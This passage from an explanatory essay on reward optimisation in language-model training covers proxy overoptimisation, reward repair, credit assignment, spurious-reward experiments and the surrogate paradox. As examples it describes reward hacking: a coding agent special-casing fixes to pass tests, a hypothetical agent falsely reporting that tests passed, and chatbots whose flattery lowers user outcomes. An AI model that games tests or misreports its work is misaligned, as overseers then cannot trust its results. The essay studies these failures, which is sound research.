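So a developer should let the divergence K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, by about 2.3 units for every tenfold increase in M. Going further risks fitting the proxy's mistakes, and stopping earlier wastes some of the feedback. By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on K by only about 40%.

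In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. But for the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, which excludes the rare disasters that cause the failure in the example with a correlation of 0.83. The experiments chose among or reweighted existing responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human judges to future work.

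### Repairing a proxy

A developer who sees the true reward falling can collect new feedback and retrain the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), proxies trained only on an expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps in every round, while proxies also trained on the expert's written comments held up better.

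Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and learn a correction to add to it. Their method needs a reference policy, which can be quite a poor one, and repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from the reference policy, and ask which is better.
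3. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, and start again.

In step 3, the method leaves the reward unchanged where the original proxy matched the person's judgement. Where the two differed, it favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better one's, on the assumption that most bad proxies over-reward something. For the coding agent, a reviewer would reject the special-cased fixes, and the correction would reduce the reward for special-casing without changing the reward for real fixes. With the invented figures, a deduction of more than 25 points would make real fixes the most rewarding approach.

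The method guarantees that if another round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. It is therefore not reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, with the reference policy as the base. The proof needs strong assumptions. The person must never make a mistake and must judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. The data must include every possible pair of runs, the repaired reward must agree with all of the person's answers, and training must find the best policy for that reward.

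Those assumptions did not hold in the experiments, where simulated people gave noisy answers based on total reward. The repaired rewards still produced policies better than the reference policy in all four tasks, usually with fewer comparisons than rival methods needed. Even a reference policy that acted at random was useful for comparison, although a guarantee of doing no worse than random is weak. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs. The repairs had fixed the mistakes that earlier policies exploited, and longer training presumably produced policies that exploited others.

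### When the theory permits trust

A developer can trust an increase in reward if the proxy's errors are the kind of pure noise Gao and colleagues describe, because the true reward then also rises, though by less. Without that assumption, the developer needs the condition behind Laidlaw's bound to hold. The proxy gain must exceed √((1 − r²) · χ²), and the new policy must do only things the base policy sometimes does. For a chatbot, the developer can measure the proxy gain and estimate the distance χ². The correlation r is harder to measure because it requires true rewards for a sample of responses.

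A random sample can easily miss rare bad responses. In the example with a correlation of 0.83, a developer who carefully graded 100 responses would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the bound would seem to allow unlimited optimisation. If the bad response made up one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the true correlation would be 0.99998. Best-of-n sampling would need nearly 290,000 draws to fall below the base policy, but the top-scoring response would be just as bad. Reinforcement learning might fall below the base policy sooner, because it makes a rewarded response more likely each time it occurs.

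Meta's study of Love reactions reported a correlation of 0.95 across the averages of ten chatbots. That figure cannot be used as r in the bound, because r is the correlation across individual responses from one model.

Mathematically, serious harm requires responses that have a high proxy reward and are rare under the base policy, so a developer looking for them should grade the highest-scoring responses first. In the original example, someone who draws 100 responses and reads only the one with the highest proxy reward has a 63% chance of finding the bad response, compared with 1% for someone who reads a single response at random.

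## Does expected reward measure what a behaviour contributes to reward?

Even when reward and the intended outcome agree perfectly, a behaviour can have a high expected reward without contributing to it. Suppose a coding agent sometimes ends a file with the comment "All done", which has no effect on whether the tests pass. Half of its tasks are easy and half are hard. It passes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and it adds the comment on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones.

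| | Share of these attempts on easy tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| With the comment | 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 |
| Without the comment | 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 |

The comment is associated with a gain of 36 percentage points, but its causal effect is zero, since deleting it would not change any result. Ranking behaviours by average reward would place this one high. The training algorithm has more information than those two averages, so it doesn't necessarily make the same mistake.

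### What the policy gradient compares

Most algorithms for training language models estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises expected reward fastest:

∇J = the average of [ Q(s, a) − b(s) ] · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here a is an action the agent took in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average reward that follows it. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The baseline b(s) is a number that may depend on the situation but not on the action.

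On an easy task, 80% of attempts include the comment, and they earn an average reward of 0.9. With a baseline of zero, each of these attempts pushes the comment's score in the model up in proportion to 1 − 0.8, for a total contribution of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144. Attempts without the comment push the score down by the same total, 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. The upward and downward contributions also cancel on hard tasks, at 0.048 each, so the 36-point gap has no effect on the average update.

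They cancel because the agent chooses its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current situation. Among attempts that reach the same situation, chance alone determines which ones add the comment, as in a randomised trial run separately for each situation. A developer who stored the probabilities can also correct the log by weighting each attempt by 1 divided by the probability of the choice it made. The average reward is then 0.6 both with and without the comment.

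This only works if the agent sometimes chooses differently in the same situation. The physicians in the earlier example gave every older patient the same treatment, so their records contained no comparison within an age group. Similarly, if an agent added the comment on every easy task, there would be no easy tasks without the comment to compare against.

Confounding can also enter through a learned reward. Meta's reward model learned that "bye" is correlated with hearts, and a reward model trained on this agent's log might likewise reward "All done". The comment would then actually raise reward, and the policy gradient would correctly reinforce it.

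### Advantage as a causal effect

If the baseline is V(s), the policy's average reward in the situation, the bracket in the formula is the advantage. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan and colleagues apply their comparison with what would normally have happened to any result X:

effect of a on X = E[X | s, a] − E[X | s].

When X is the total reward, this is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The formula can be written without the "do" operator because the agent is assumed to see everything relevant, so no hidden factor can influence both its choice and its reward.

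In a version of their example, an agent takes ten steps, and on each it goes up, which earns 1, or down, which earns 0. No step affects the next. If it goes up half the time, its expected total after going down on the first step is 4.5. If it then learns to go up 90% of the time on the other nine steps, that total rises to 8.1, although going down still earns nothing. The advantage of going down on the first step is −0.5 in both cases, because the subtraction removes the expected reward from the other nine steps.

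The advantage still depends on what the policy already does. Going up earns 1 more than going down, but its advantage is 1 − π(up), which is 0.5 when the agent goes up half the time and 0.01 when it goes up 99% of the time. A behaviour with an advantage near zero may therefore be useless, or it may be indispensable but something the agent already does almost every time.

### One score for a whole attempt

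As described earlier, language-model training usually scores each attempt against the average for several attempts at the same prompt. The popular method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation, so attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If four in ten attempts at a task pass, each pass counts for +1.22 and each failure for −0.82. If nine in ten pass, each pass counts for only +0.33. Comparing attempts at the same task removes whatever they have in common, including the task's difficulty and the strictness of its tests, so a behaviour gets little credit for appearing on easy tasks.

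Differences between the attempts remain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token (a word or part of a word) receives the advantage of the whole response, whatever its position. Suppose that the agent passes half its attempts at one task and adds "All done" mainly when its code looks right, in 80% of the attempts that will pass and 20% of those that will fail. Then 80% of the attempts with the comment pass, compared with 20% of those without it, even though the prompt is the same. Comparing whole attempts doesn't account for the fact that the agent chose whether to add the comment after seeing its own code.

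Over many attempts the pushes still cancel, because any given piece of code receives the same score with or without the useless habit, but within a single group they usually don't. If half of 16 attempts contain the habit, and half of all attempts pass, chance alone produces a difference in pass rates with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Averaging over a thousand such prompts reduces this to less than one point. With one score per attempt, it therefore takes many attempts to find out which step mattered, and useless habits can become more or less common in the meantime.

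### Changes to a disposition

An advantage belongs to one action in one situation, but the update changes weights that the model uses everywhere. With a small step size η, rewarding action a in situation s changes the probability of another action a′ in another situation s′ by roughly

change in log π(a′ | s′) ≈ η · A(s, a) · [ ∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a′ | s′) ].

The bracket measures how far the two choices depend on the same weights in the same way. It depends on how the network works and does not include reward. Suppose that stating answers firmly raises a model's score in arithmetic. The developer could estimate that effect perfectly and still not know whether the update also makes the model firmer about drug doses, which nobody scored.

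An action's causal effect on reward therefore differs from the causal effect that rewarding the action has on the model. Mallen's selection model assumes that training credits the pattern responsible for the reward, but training can use the correct advantage for an action and still credit a different pattern.

### Policy confounding

An agent's own habits can create misleading correlations between what it sees and what earns reward. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses this problem, called policy confounding, with a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts on square 2 and earns a reward of 1 by fetching a key from the left end and then opening a door at the right end. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key by the time it reaches square 3, so from there it can act on its position alone without losing any reward. An agent that does this will try to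 open the door even if it is started on square 6 without the key.

The reward for being at the door is 1 under the agent's usual policy, but it could be 0 or 1 under do(at the door), because the agent may not have the key. Similarly, a coding agent that always runs the tests before writing its final report might learn that being asked for a report means the tests have passed. If a user interrupts it early to ask for a report, it could then falsely report that the tests passed.

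Suau argues that training with advantages makes such habits less likely. Suppose that the agent tracks only its position, and that on 95% of its visits to a square it has the key and moves right, which leads to a reward of 1. The other visits lead to 0. Without a baseline, each common visit pushes the weights with a strength of 1 and the rare visits don't push at all. With a baseline of 0.95, the common visits count for +0.05 and the rare ones for −0.95, so the rare visits, which reveal that the key matters, have far more weight. In general,

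advantage = (1 − share of visits) × (value of this case − average value of the other cases).

In three simple environments, agents that learned from raw action values failed when they left their usual paths, but agents that learned from advantages did not.

Suau acknowledges that subtracting the baseline doesn't change the exact policy gradient. Subtracting it helps because training in practice uses small batches, in which the agent may happen to have the key on every visit to a square. The advantage also can't give weight to cases that never occur. If an agent follows the same path every time, it never visits the square without the key, and the remedy is to put it in unusual positions on purpose.

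### Replaying an attempt

Counterfactual methods try to divide credit among the steps of a single attempt by estimating how it would have gone if some steps had been different. Suppose the coding agent finds the fault half the time and, when it does, makes the right edit 80% of the time. It passes only if it does both, so its average pass rate is 40%. In one attempt it finds the fault, makes the right edit, adds "All done" and passes. Four ways of assigning credit to these steps give different results.

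| Step | One score for the attempt | Advantage of each step | Redo that step alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fault | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Makes the right edit | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Adds "All done" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Each advantage is the change in the chance of passing, which rises from 40% to 80% when the agent finds the fault and to 100% when it edits the code correctly. The next column shows the effect of replacing one step with a fresh draw from the policy and keeping the rest where possible. Its values total 0.70, more than the 0.60 by which the attempt beat the average, because they count some of the steps' joint contribution twice. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be redone. Redoing the fault-finding lowers the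 chance of passing by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.4 if the edit has already been redone, so its Shapley value is 0.45.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, propose this method for reinforcement learning and prove that it meets four criteria:

- **Causal admissibility:** an action that did not cause the outcome gets no credit.
- **Causal power:** an action that did cause it gets some.
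- **Causal normality:** an action gets more credit for going against what the baseline policy would probably have done.
- **Causal effect scaling:** with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

A choice between skill and luck illustrates the difference from earlier methods. The agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Under a random policy, both branches give a reward half the time, so the advantage of the first action is zero whichever branch it leads to. In successful attempts, the Shapley method gives the first action more credit if it led to the skill branch than if it led to the luck branch. Both the Shapley method and the advantage correctly give no credit to the last action on the luck branch. Hindsight credit assignment, an earlier method that measures how much more likely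 an action looks once the outcome is known, fails here because both branches end in the same observation.

When trained on a 100-step version without added reward noise, several older methods did as well as or better than the Shapley method. With heavy noise, the Shapley method beat all ten other methods, because the noise is the same in the original attempt and the replay and cancels out. It was also the only method that kept working beyond ten steps on a puzzle that required a long run of correct choices. However, it used 16 replays per attempt on that puzzle and did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

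Credit also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues examined a 13-step route through a locked door. When the baseline was an agent that moves at random, every step earned similar credit, since each was necessary. When it was an agent that already heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door earned almost no credit.

The gains may be smaller for language models. A replay can reuse the original luck only while its situation matches the original, and changing one word changes the situation for every later word. Li and colleagues also prove that their redistribution of reward leaves the average policy gradient and the best policy unchanged. Better credit assignment can speed up learning and explain an attempt, but it doesn't change which behaviours the reward favours.

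### Rewards from a coin toss

If the average update follows causal effects, a reward unrelated to behaviour should teach the model nothing on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO each time and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

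| A response earned reward if | Change in MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | +29.1 points |
| it matched the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| it matched a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | +21.4 |
| it put an answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The model often reasoned by writing Python code, although it could not run it. With coin-toss rewards, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to 95.6%, even though writing code had the same expected reward as not writing it and no causal effect on reward. The growth of a behaviour during training therefore does not by itself show that reward favoured it.

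The gains occurred mostly in Qwen models. With coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models usually stayed flat or got worse. On AIME 2025, competition problems written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues also compared what correlates with writing code with the effects of making the model write it. They forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

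| Model | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

The observed difference predicted the direction of the effect in all four models, but not its size. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its responses, so treating the observed difference as causal would predict a fall of less than 2 points, but the actual fall was 19. The forced sentence may have done more than add code, because these models are very sensitive to prompts. Even meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy.

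### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping limits only the token's decreases, and random updates leave it more likely than before. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, so clipping doesn't favour it in this way. Clipping therefore steadily pushes the model towards whatever it already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance.

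Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and training often improved accuracy without it. They also calculate that the clipping term is at least 17 times smaller than the main one. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares typical sizes. With random rewards the main term averages zero, so a small clipping term could still matter after hundreds of steps if its effect is always in the same direction. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. That could explain why a strong model deteriorates less, but it isn't clear why the model would improve.

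Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem from a benchmark released later. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only when it was rewarded for accuracy. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of memorised answers to a few middle layers of the network. Scaling particular neurons there raised or lowered the model's accuracy on the leaked problems, which is good evidence that this retrieval circuit helps cause the gains.

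Memorisation probably isn't the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic arithmetic with OLMo 2. They trained two versions of the model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main training on text, and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data.

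| Source of the responses | Model that learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. The bracket in the formula for dispositions represents this effect, because the same credit for the same words changes two networks in different ways. The best runs look impressive partly because somebody selected them for their accuracy, which brings back the information that the random reward left out. The averages are a better guide to what a single run would do.

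The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that random rewards helped Qwen when training used 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts they barely helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. For a version of OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32% but left its other skills largely intact. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

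A rise in a benchmark score after training does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that Qwen models can show large gains without any genuine improvement in capability.

### Settling a particular case

For a behaviour like the "All done" comment, the easiest check is to delete it from finished attempts and rerun the tests. If no result changes, the comment contributed nothing to the reward on those attempts.

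Deleting a behaviour isn't enough to measure its effect if it shapes what comes after it, as planning before writing code does. A developer can instead save attempts at the point where the behaviour might begin, randomly force or block it with equal probability, and let the agent finish. Both groups then have a similar mix of tasks and of promising and unpromising starts. If about 60% of attempts pass, detecting a 5-percentage-point change in the pass rate takes roughly 1,500 attempts in each group. Forcing the behaviour in more than one way helps to separate its effect from that of the particular instruction used to force it.

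Finding out whether reward made the behaviour more common requires a different experiment. The developer trains several copies of the model with the real reward and several more with the rewards shuffled among the attempts at each prompt. Each prompt keeps the same number of passes and failures, but they no longer depend on what the agent did. If the behaviour spreads equally in both sets, its expected reward was not the reason. If it spreads only with the real reward, the reward helped cause this, but the behaviour may still have spread alongside something else that earned the reward. To check, the developer can train more copies with the real reward while randomly blocking or forcing the behaviour in each attempt, so that it is no longer correlated with other causes of success.

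## Does an effect on the proxy imply an effect on the outcome?

Even if a developer's experiments show that a behaviour raises the proxy reward, the behaviour may not help users. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades. A trial can take ten years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often use a quicker surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

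The US Food and Drug Administration approves some drugs early because of their effect on a surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives examples of this succeeding and failing. The diabetes drug Jardiance was approved for its effect on blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced visible plaque in the brain but made no difference to patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

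For a language model, the behaviour corresponds to the treatment, the proxy reward to the surrogate, and the deployment outcome to the patient's survival. Statisticians developed this theory for medicine, so applying their results to language models is an extrapolation.

### The heart-drug trial

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether they also prevented deaths. Researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out.

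According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to receive either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results for two of the drugs were alarming.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
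|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) says that mistaken trust in these drugs had already caused thousands of deaths.

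A drug had already suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the comparison, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. Ordinary medical records might also have hidden the harm. In this trial and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared these groups might have credited the drugs with the difference, when the patients who responded easily were already at lower risk.

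### The surrogate paradox

This kind of reversal is the surrogate paradox. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, use a strict definition. For a treatment T, a surrogate S and an outcome Y, where 1 is the better value of S and Y, the paradox occurs when all of the following hold:

- The treatment raises the surrogate: E[S | do(T = 1)] > E[S | do(T = 0)].
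- Raising the surrogate would by itself improve the outcome: E[Y | do(S = 1)] > E[Y | do(S = 0)].
- The treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse: E[Y | do(T = 1)] < E[Y | do(T = 0)].

We don't know whether the heart drugs meet this definition. The researchers could not suppress the extra beats without giving a drug, so the trial does not show whether suppression itself saves lives.

A linear example with invented figures shows how the paradox can arise. A developer gives a chatbot a warmer tone and measures approval, the share of users who like its answers. The outcome is the share of users who solve their problem. The warmer tone raises approval by 0.10. Approval does some good, because people are more likely to follow advice they like, and each unit of approval adds 0.5 to the outcome. But the warmer chatbot also leaves more of its users' mistakes uncorrected, which directly costs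 0.08. The net effect is

0.10 × 0.5 − 0.08 = −0.03.

Approval has risen by ten points, but three fewer users in a hundred solve their problem. A developer who overlooked the direct harm would have predicted that five more in a hundred would solve it.

Suppose clearer explanations raise approval by 0.06 and do no direct harm. They would help three more users in every hundred, but a reward based on approval would still be higher for the warmer tone.

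The paradox can occur even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Yin and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work that uses invented figures for a heart drug and two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. The effects are in percentage points.

| | Smaller group (30%) | Larger group (70%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on having a steady heartbeat | −19 | +97 | +62.2 |
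| Steady heartbeat's effect on survival | +98 | +1 | +30.1 |
| Drug's effect on survival | −18.6 | +1.0 | −4.9 |

The drug steadies the heartbeat of people who would nearly all survive anyway, and disrupts the heartbeat of some people whose survival depends on a steady one. Multiplying the drug's average effect on heartbeat by the average effect of a steady heartbeat on survival would predict 19 more survivors per hundred people, but there are five fewer. A warmer tone could fail in the same way if it pleased the many users who follow good advice regardless and irritated the few who follow it only when they like the chatbot.

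In these examples the surrogate does some good, but often a proxy is only correlated with the outcome. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several forms of the law. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. The application to reward is also Manheim and Garrabrant's, since they discuss machine learning and AI alignment.

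In the warmer-tone example, approval might correlate with solved problems only because easy questions lead to both. The 0.5 would then be zero, and the warmer tone would have a net effect of −0.08. This failure can begin with the first small change, unlike those that appear when a developer optimises a correlated proxy too hard.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging a surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. In plain words, they are:

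- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the warmer tone did by leaving mistakes uncorrected?
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together, as easy questions might?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it, as in the two groups of heart patients?

If the answer to each question is "probably not", a developer has more reason to trust the surrogate. Answering these questions takes judgement, but the developer can consider them before collecting any outcome data.

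There are also formal conditions that data can test. In a randomised comparison, the paradox cannot occur if all of these hold:

- **The whole distribution of the surrogate rises.** Whatever threshold one picks, at least as many treated as untreated people exceed it.
- **A higher surrogate never goes with a worse average outcome** among untreated people.
- **Treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value**, on average.

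*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of the last two conditions from a 2011 paper by Wu and others. Under these conditions, if treated people kept their surrogate values but had the outcomes typical of untreated people with those values, their higher surrogate values would give them an average outcome at least as good as the untreated group's. Their real outcomes are at least as good as these hypothetical ones, so the treatment can't have done harm on average.

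A developer can test whether approval rises across the whole range by randomly assigning users to two chatbots, without measuring any outcomes, but testing the other conditions requires outcome data. With those data, the developer would find that users of the warmer chatbot do 0.08 worse than equally approving users of the ordinary one. In the heart-drug example, 97% of untreated patients with an unsteady heartbeat survive, but only 10% of treated ones do.

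Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the outcome, where they no longer need the surrogate. The result applies to a later study only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same there, which they consider unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a surrogate that fails one may still show correctly whether the effect on the outcome is positive or negative.

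Yin and colleagues derive a test that needs less data. It uses outcomes from people who had the standard treatment, surrogate measurements under both treatments, and an outside estimate of γ, the average improvement in the outcome when the surrogate changes from 0 to 1 in treated people. If the treatment may also have direct effects, the paradox is impossible when

γ > P(Y = 1 | T = 0) + P(S = 0 | T = 1).

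At least a share γ of treated people would do well if their surrogate were good. At most a share P(S = 0 | T = 1) of treated people fail to do well because their surrogate is bad, so at least γ − P(S = 0 | T = 1) do well. If this lower bound is larger than the share who do well without the treatment, the treatment must help on average.

This test is very hard to pass. If half of users solved their problem with the ordinary chatbot and 40% disliked the warmer one, approval would have to raise the chance of success by more than 90 percentage points. Yin and colleagues applied their tests to blood pressure as a surrogate for survival in people with diabetes. They assumed that normal blood pressure improved survival by 0.0135, but the test required 0.927, or 0.688 if treatment worked only through blood pressure. They also proved that no weaker test would be sufficient with the same data, because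 whenever their test is not passed, some possible set of causes fits the data and produces the paradox.

A treatment that helps on average can still harm some people. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. The average outcome improves by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of people do worse than they would have without treatment. The drug warfarin carries this kind of risk, since it prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients.

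### Evidence from past interventions

A developer usually has some evidence that the proxy and the outcome are correlated, but it matters whether this evidence compares people or interventions. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction, using "surrogate" for the proxy. An individual-level association means that patients with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome. A trial-level association means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate tend to have a larger effect on the outcome. For a chatbot, each past change that the developer tested on randomly assigned users would count as a trial.

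The individual and trial levels can disagree completely. Suppose that, with every version of a chatbot, users who approve of its answers are more likely to solve their problem. The developer has tested four changes, with these invented results:

| Change | Effect on approval | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Clearer explanations | +0.06 | +0.03 |
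| More flattery | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Warmer tone | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Across the four changes, the correlation between the effect on user satisfaction and the effect on the outcome is about −0.85. The changes that users liked most did the most harm, even though satisfied users had better outcomes than dissatisfied ones throughout.

Comparing changes gives better evidence than a correlation among users because the developer wants to predict what another change will do. Random assignment rules out confounding, and the measured effect on the outcome includes direct harms, such as uncorrected mistakes, which a correlation among users can miss. Meta's correlation of 0.95 across ten chatbots is evidence of this kind, but only about hearts, not whether people were better off.

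Evidence from past interventions can still mislead. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that affects a surrogate and survival by separate routes. If all past treatments happened to have both effects, the surrogate would have predicted their effects on survival well, but it would wrongly predict an effect on survival from a new treatment that affected only the surrogate.

A good average record is also weak evidence about the next case if results vary a lot. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a prediction interval, which gives the likely range for one new trial, alongside the usual confidence interval for the average. Suppose the proxy and the outcome are measured on the same scale, and ten past changes affected them equally on average. The average gap between the two effects has a standard error of 0.01, but the true gap varied from change to change with a standard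 deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is ±0.023, while the 95% prediction interval for the next change's gap is ±0.115. If the next change raises the proxy by 0.10, its effect on the outcome could plausibly be anywhere from −0.015 to +0.215.

Hsiao and Parast use past studies to estimate the probability of the paradox directly. They fit curves that relate the outcome to the surrogate, with and without treatment, and measure how much these curves vary between studies. They then generate many plausible curves for a new study, apply them to its surrogate measurements, and count how often the predicted effect of the treatment is harmful.

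Hsiao and Parast tried this on trials of two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The surrogate was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome a longer one. The estimated probability of the paradox was 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose results showed it and 0.02 for one whose results did not. This supports the method, as Hsiao and Parast claim, but only weakly, because the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the difference between the estimates. A developer with only a few past changes to learn from would probably face similar uncertainty.

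### What changes between training and deployment

The simplest change is in the mix of cases. Suppose the warmer tone has a net effect of +0.03 in casual conversation, where there is little to correct, and −0.12 on factual questions. If 60% of users' requests are casual, the average effect is −0.03, as before. If 90% of the developer's test prompts are casual, the average effect in the test is +0.015, even though the effect on approval is the same.

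The developer can correct this by giving each kind of prompt the weight it has among real users. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) develop such a method for patients in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. They assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics respond alike in both populations, and that every kind of patient in the new population also appeared in the old one. Likewise, if nobody tested the chatbot on medical questions, weighting can't supply the missing results. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also note that their main safeguard, which concerns how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related within individuals, does not by itself rule out the usual surrogate paradox.

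Reweighting also fails when the difference arises after the surrogate is measured. Felizzi and Paracha (2026), in *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport*, simulate a cancer drug that delays tumour growth by the same amount in every scenario. Once the tumour grows, some patients receive a further treatment that prolongs life. When the drug and comparison groups are equally likely to receive this treatment, the drug adds about 1.5 months to average survival over three years. When 71% of the comparison group but only 24% of the drug group receive it, the drug shortens average survival by about 1.3 months.

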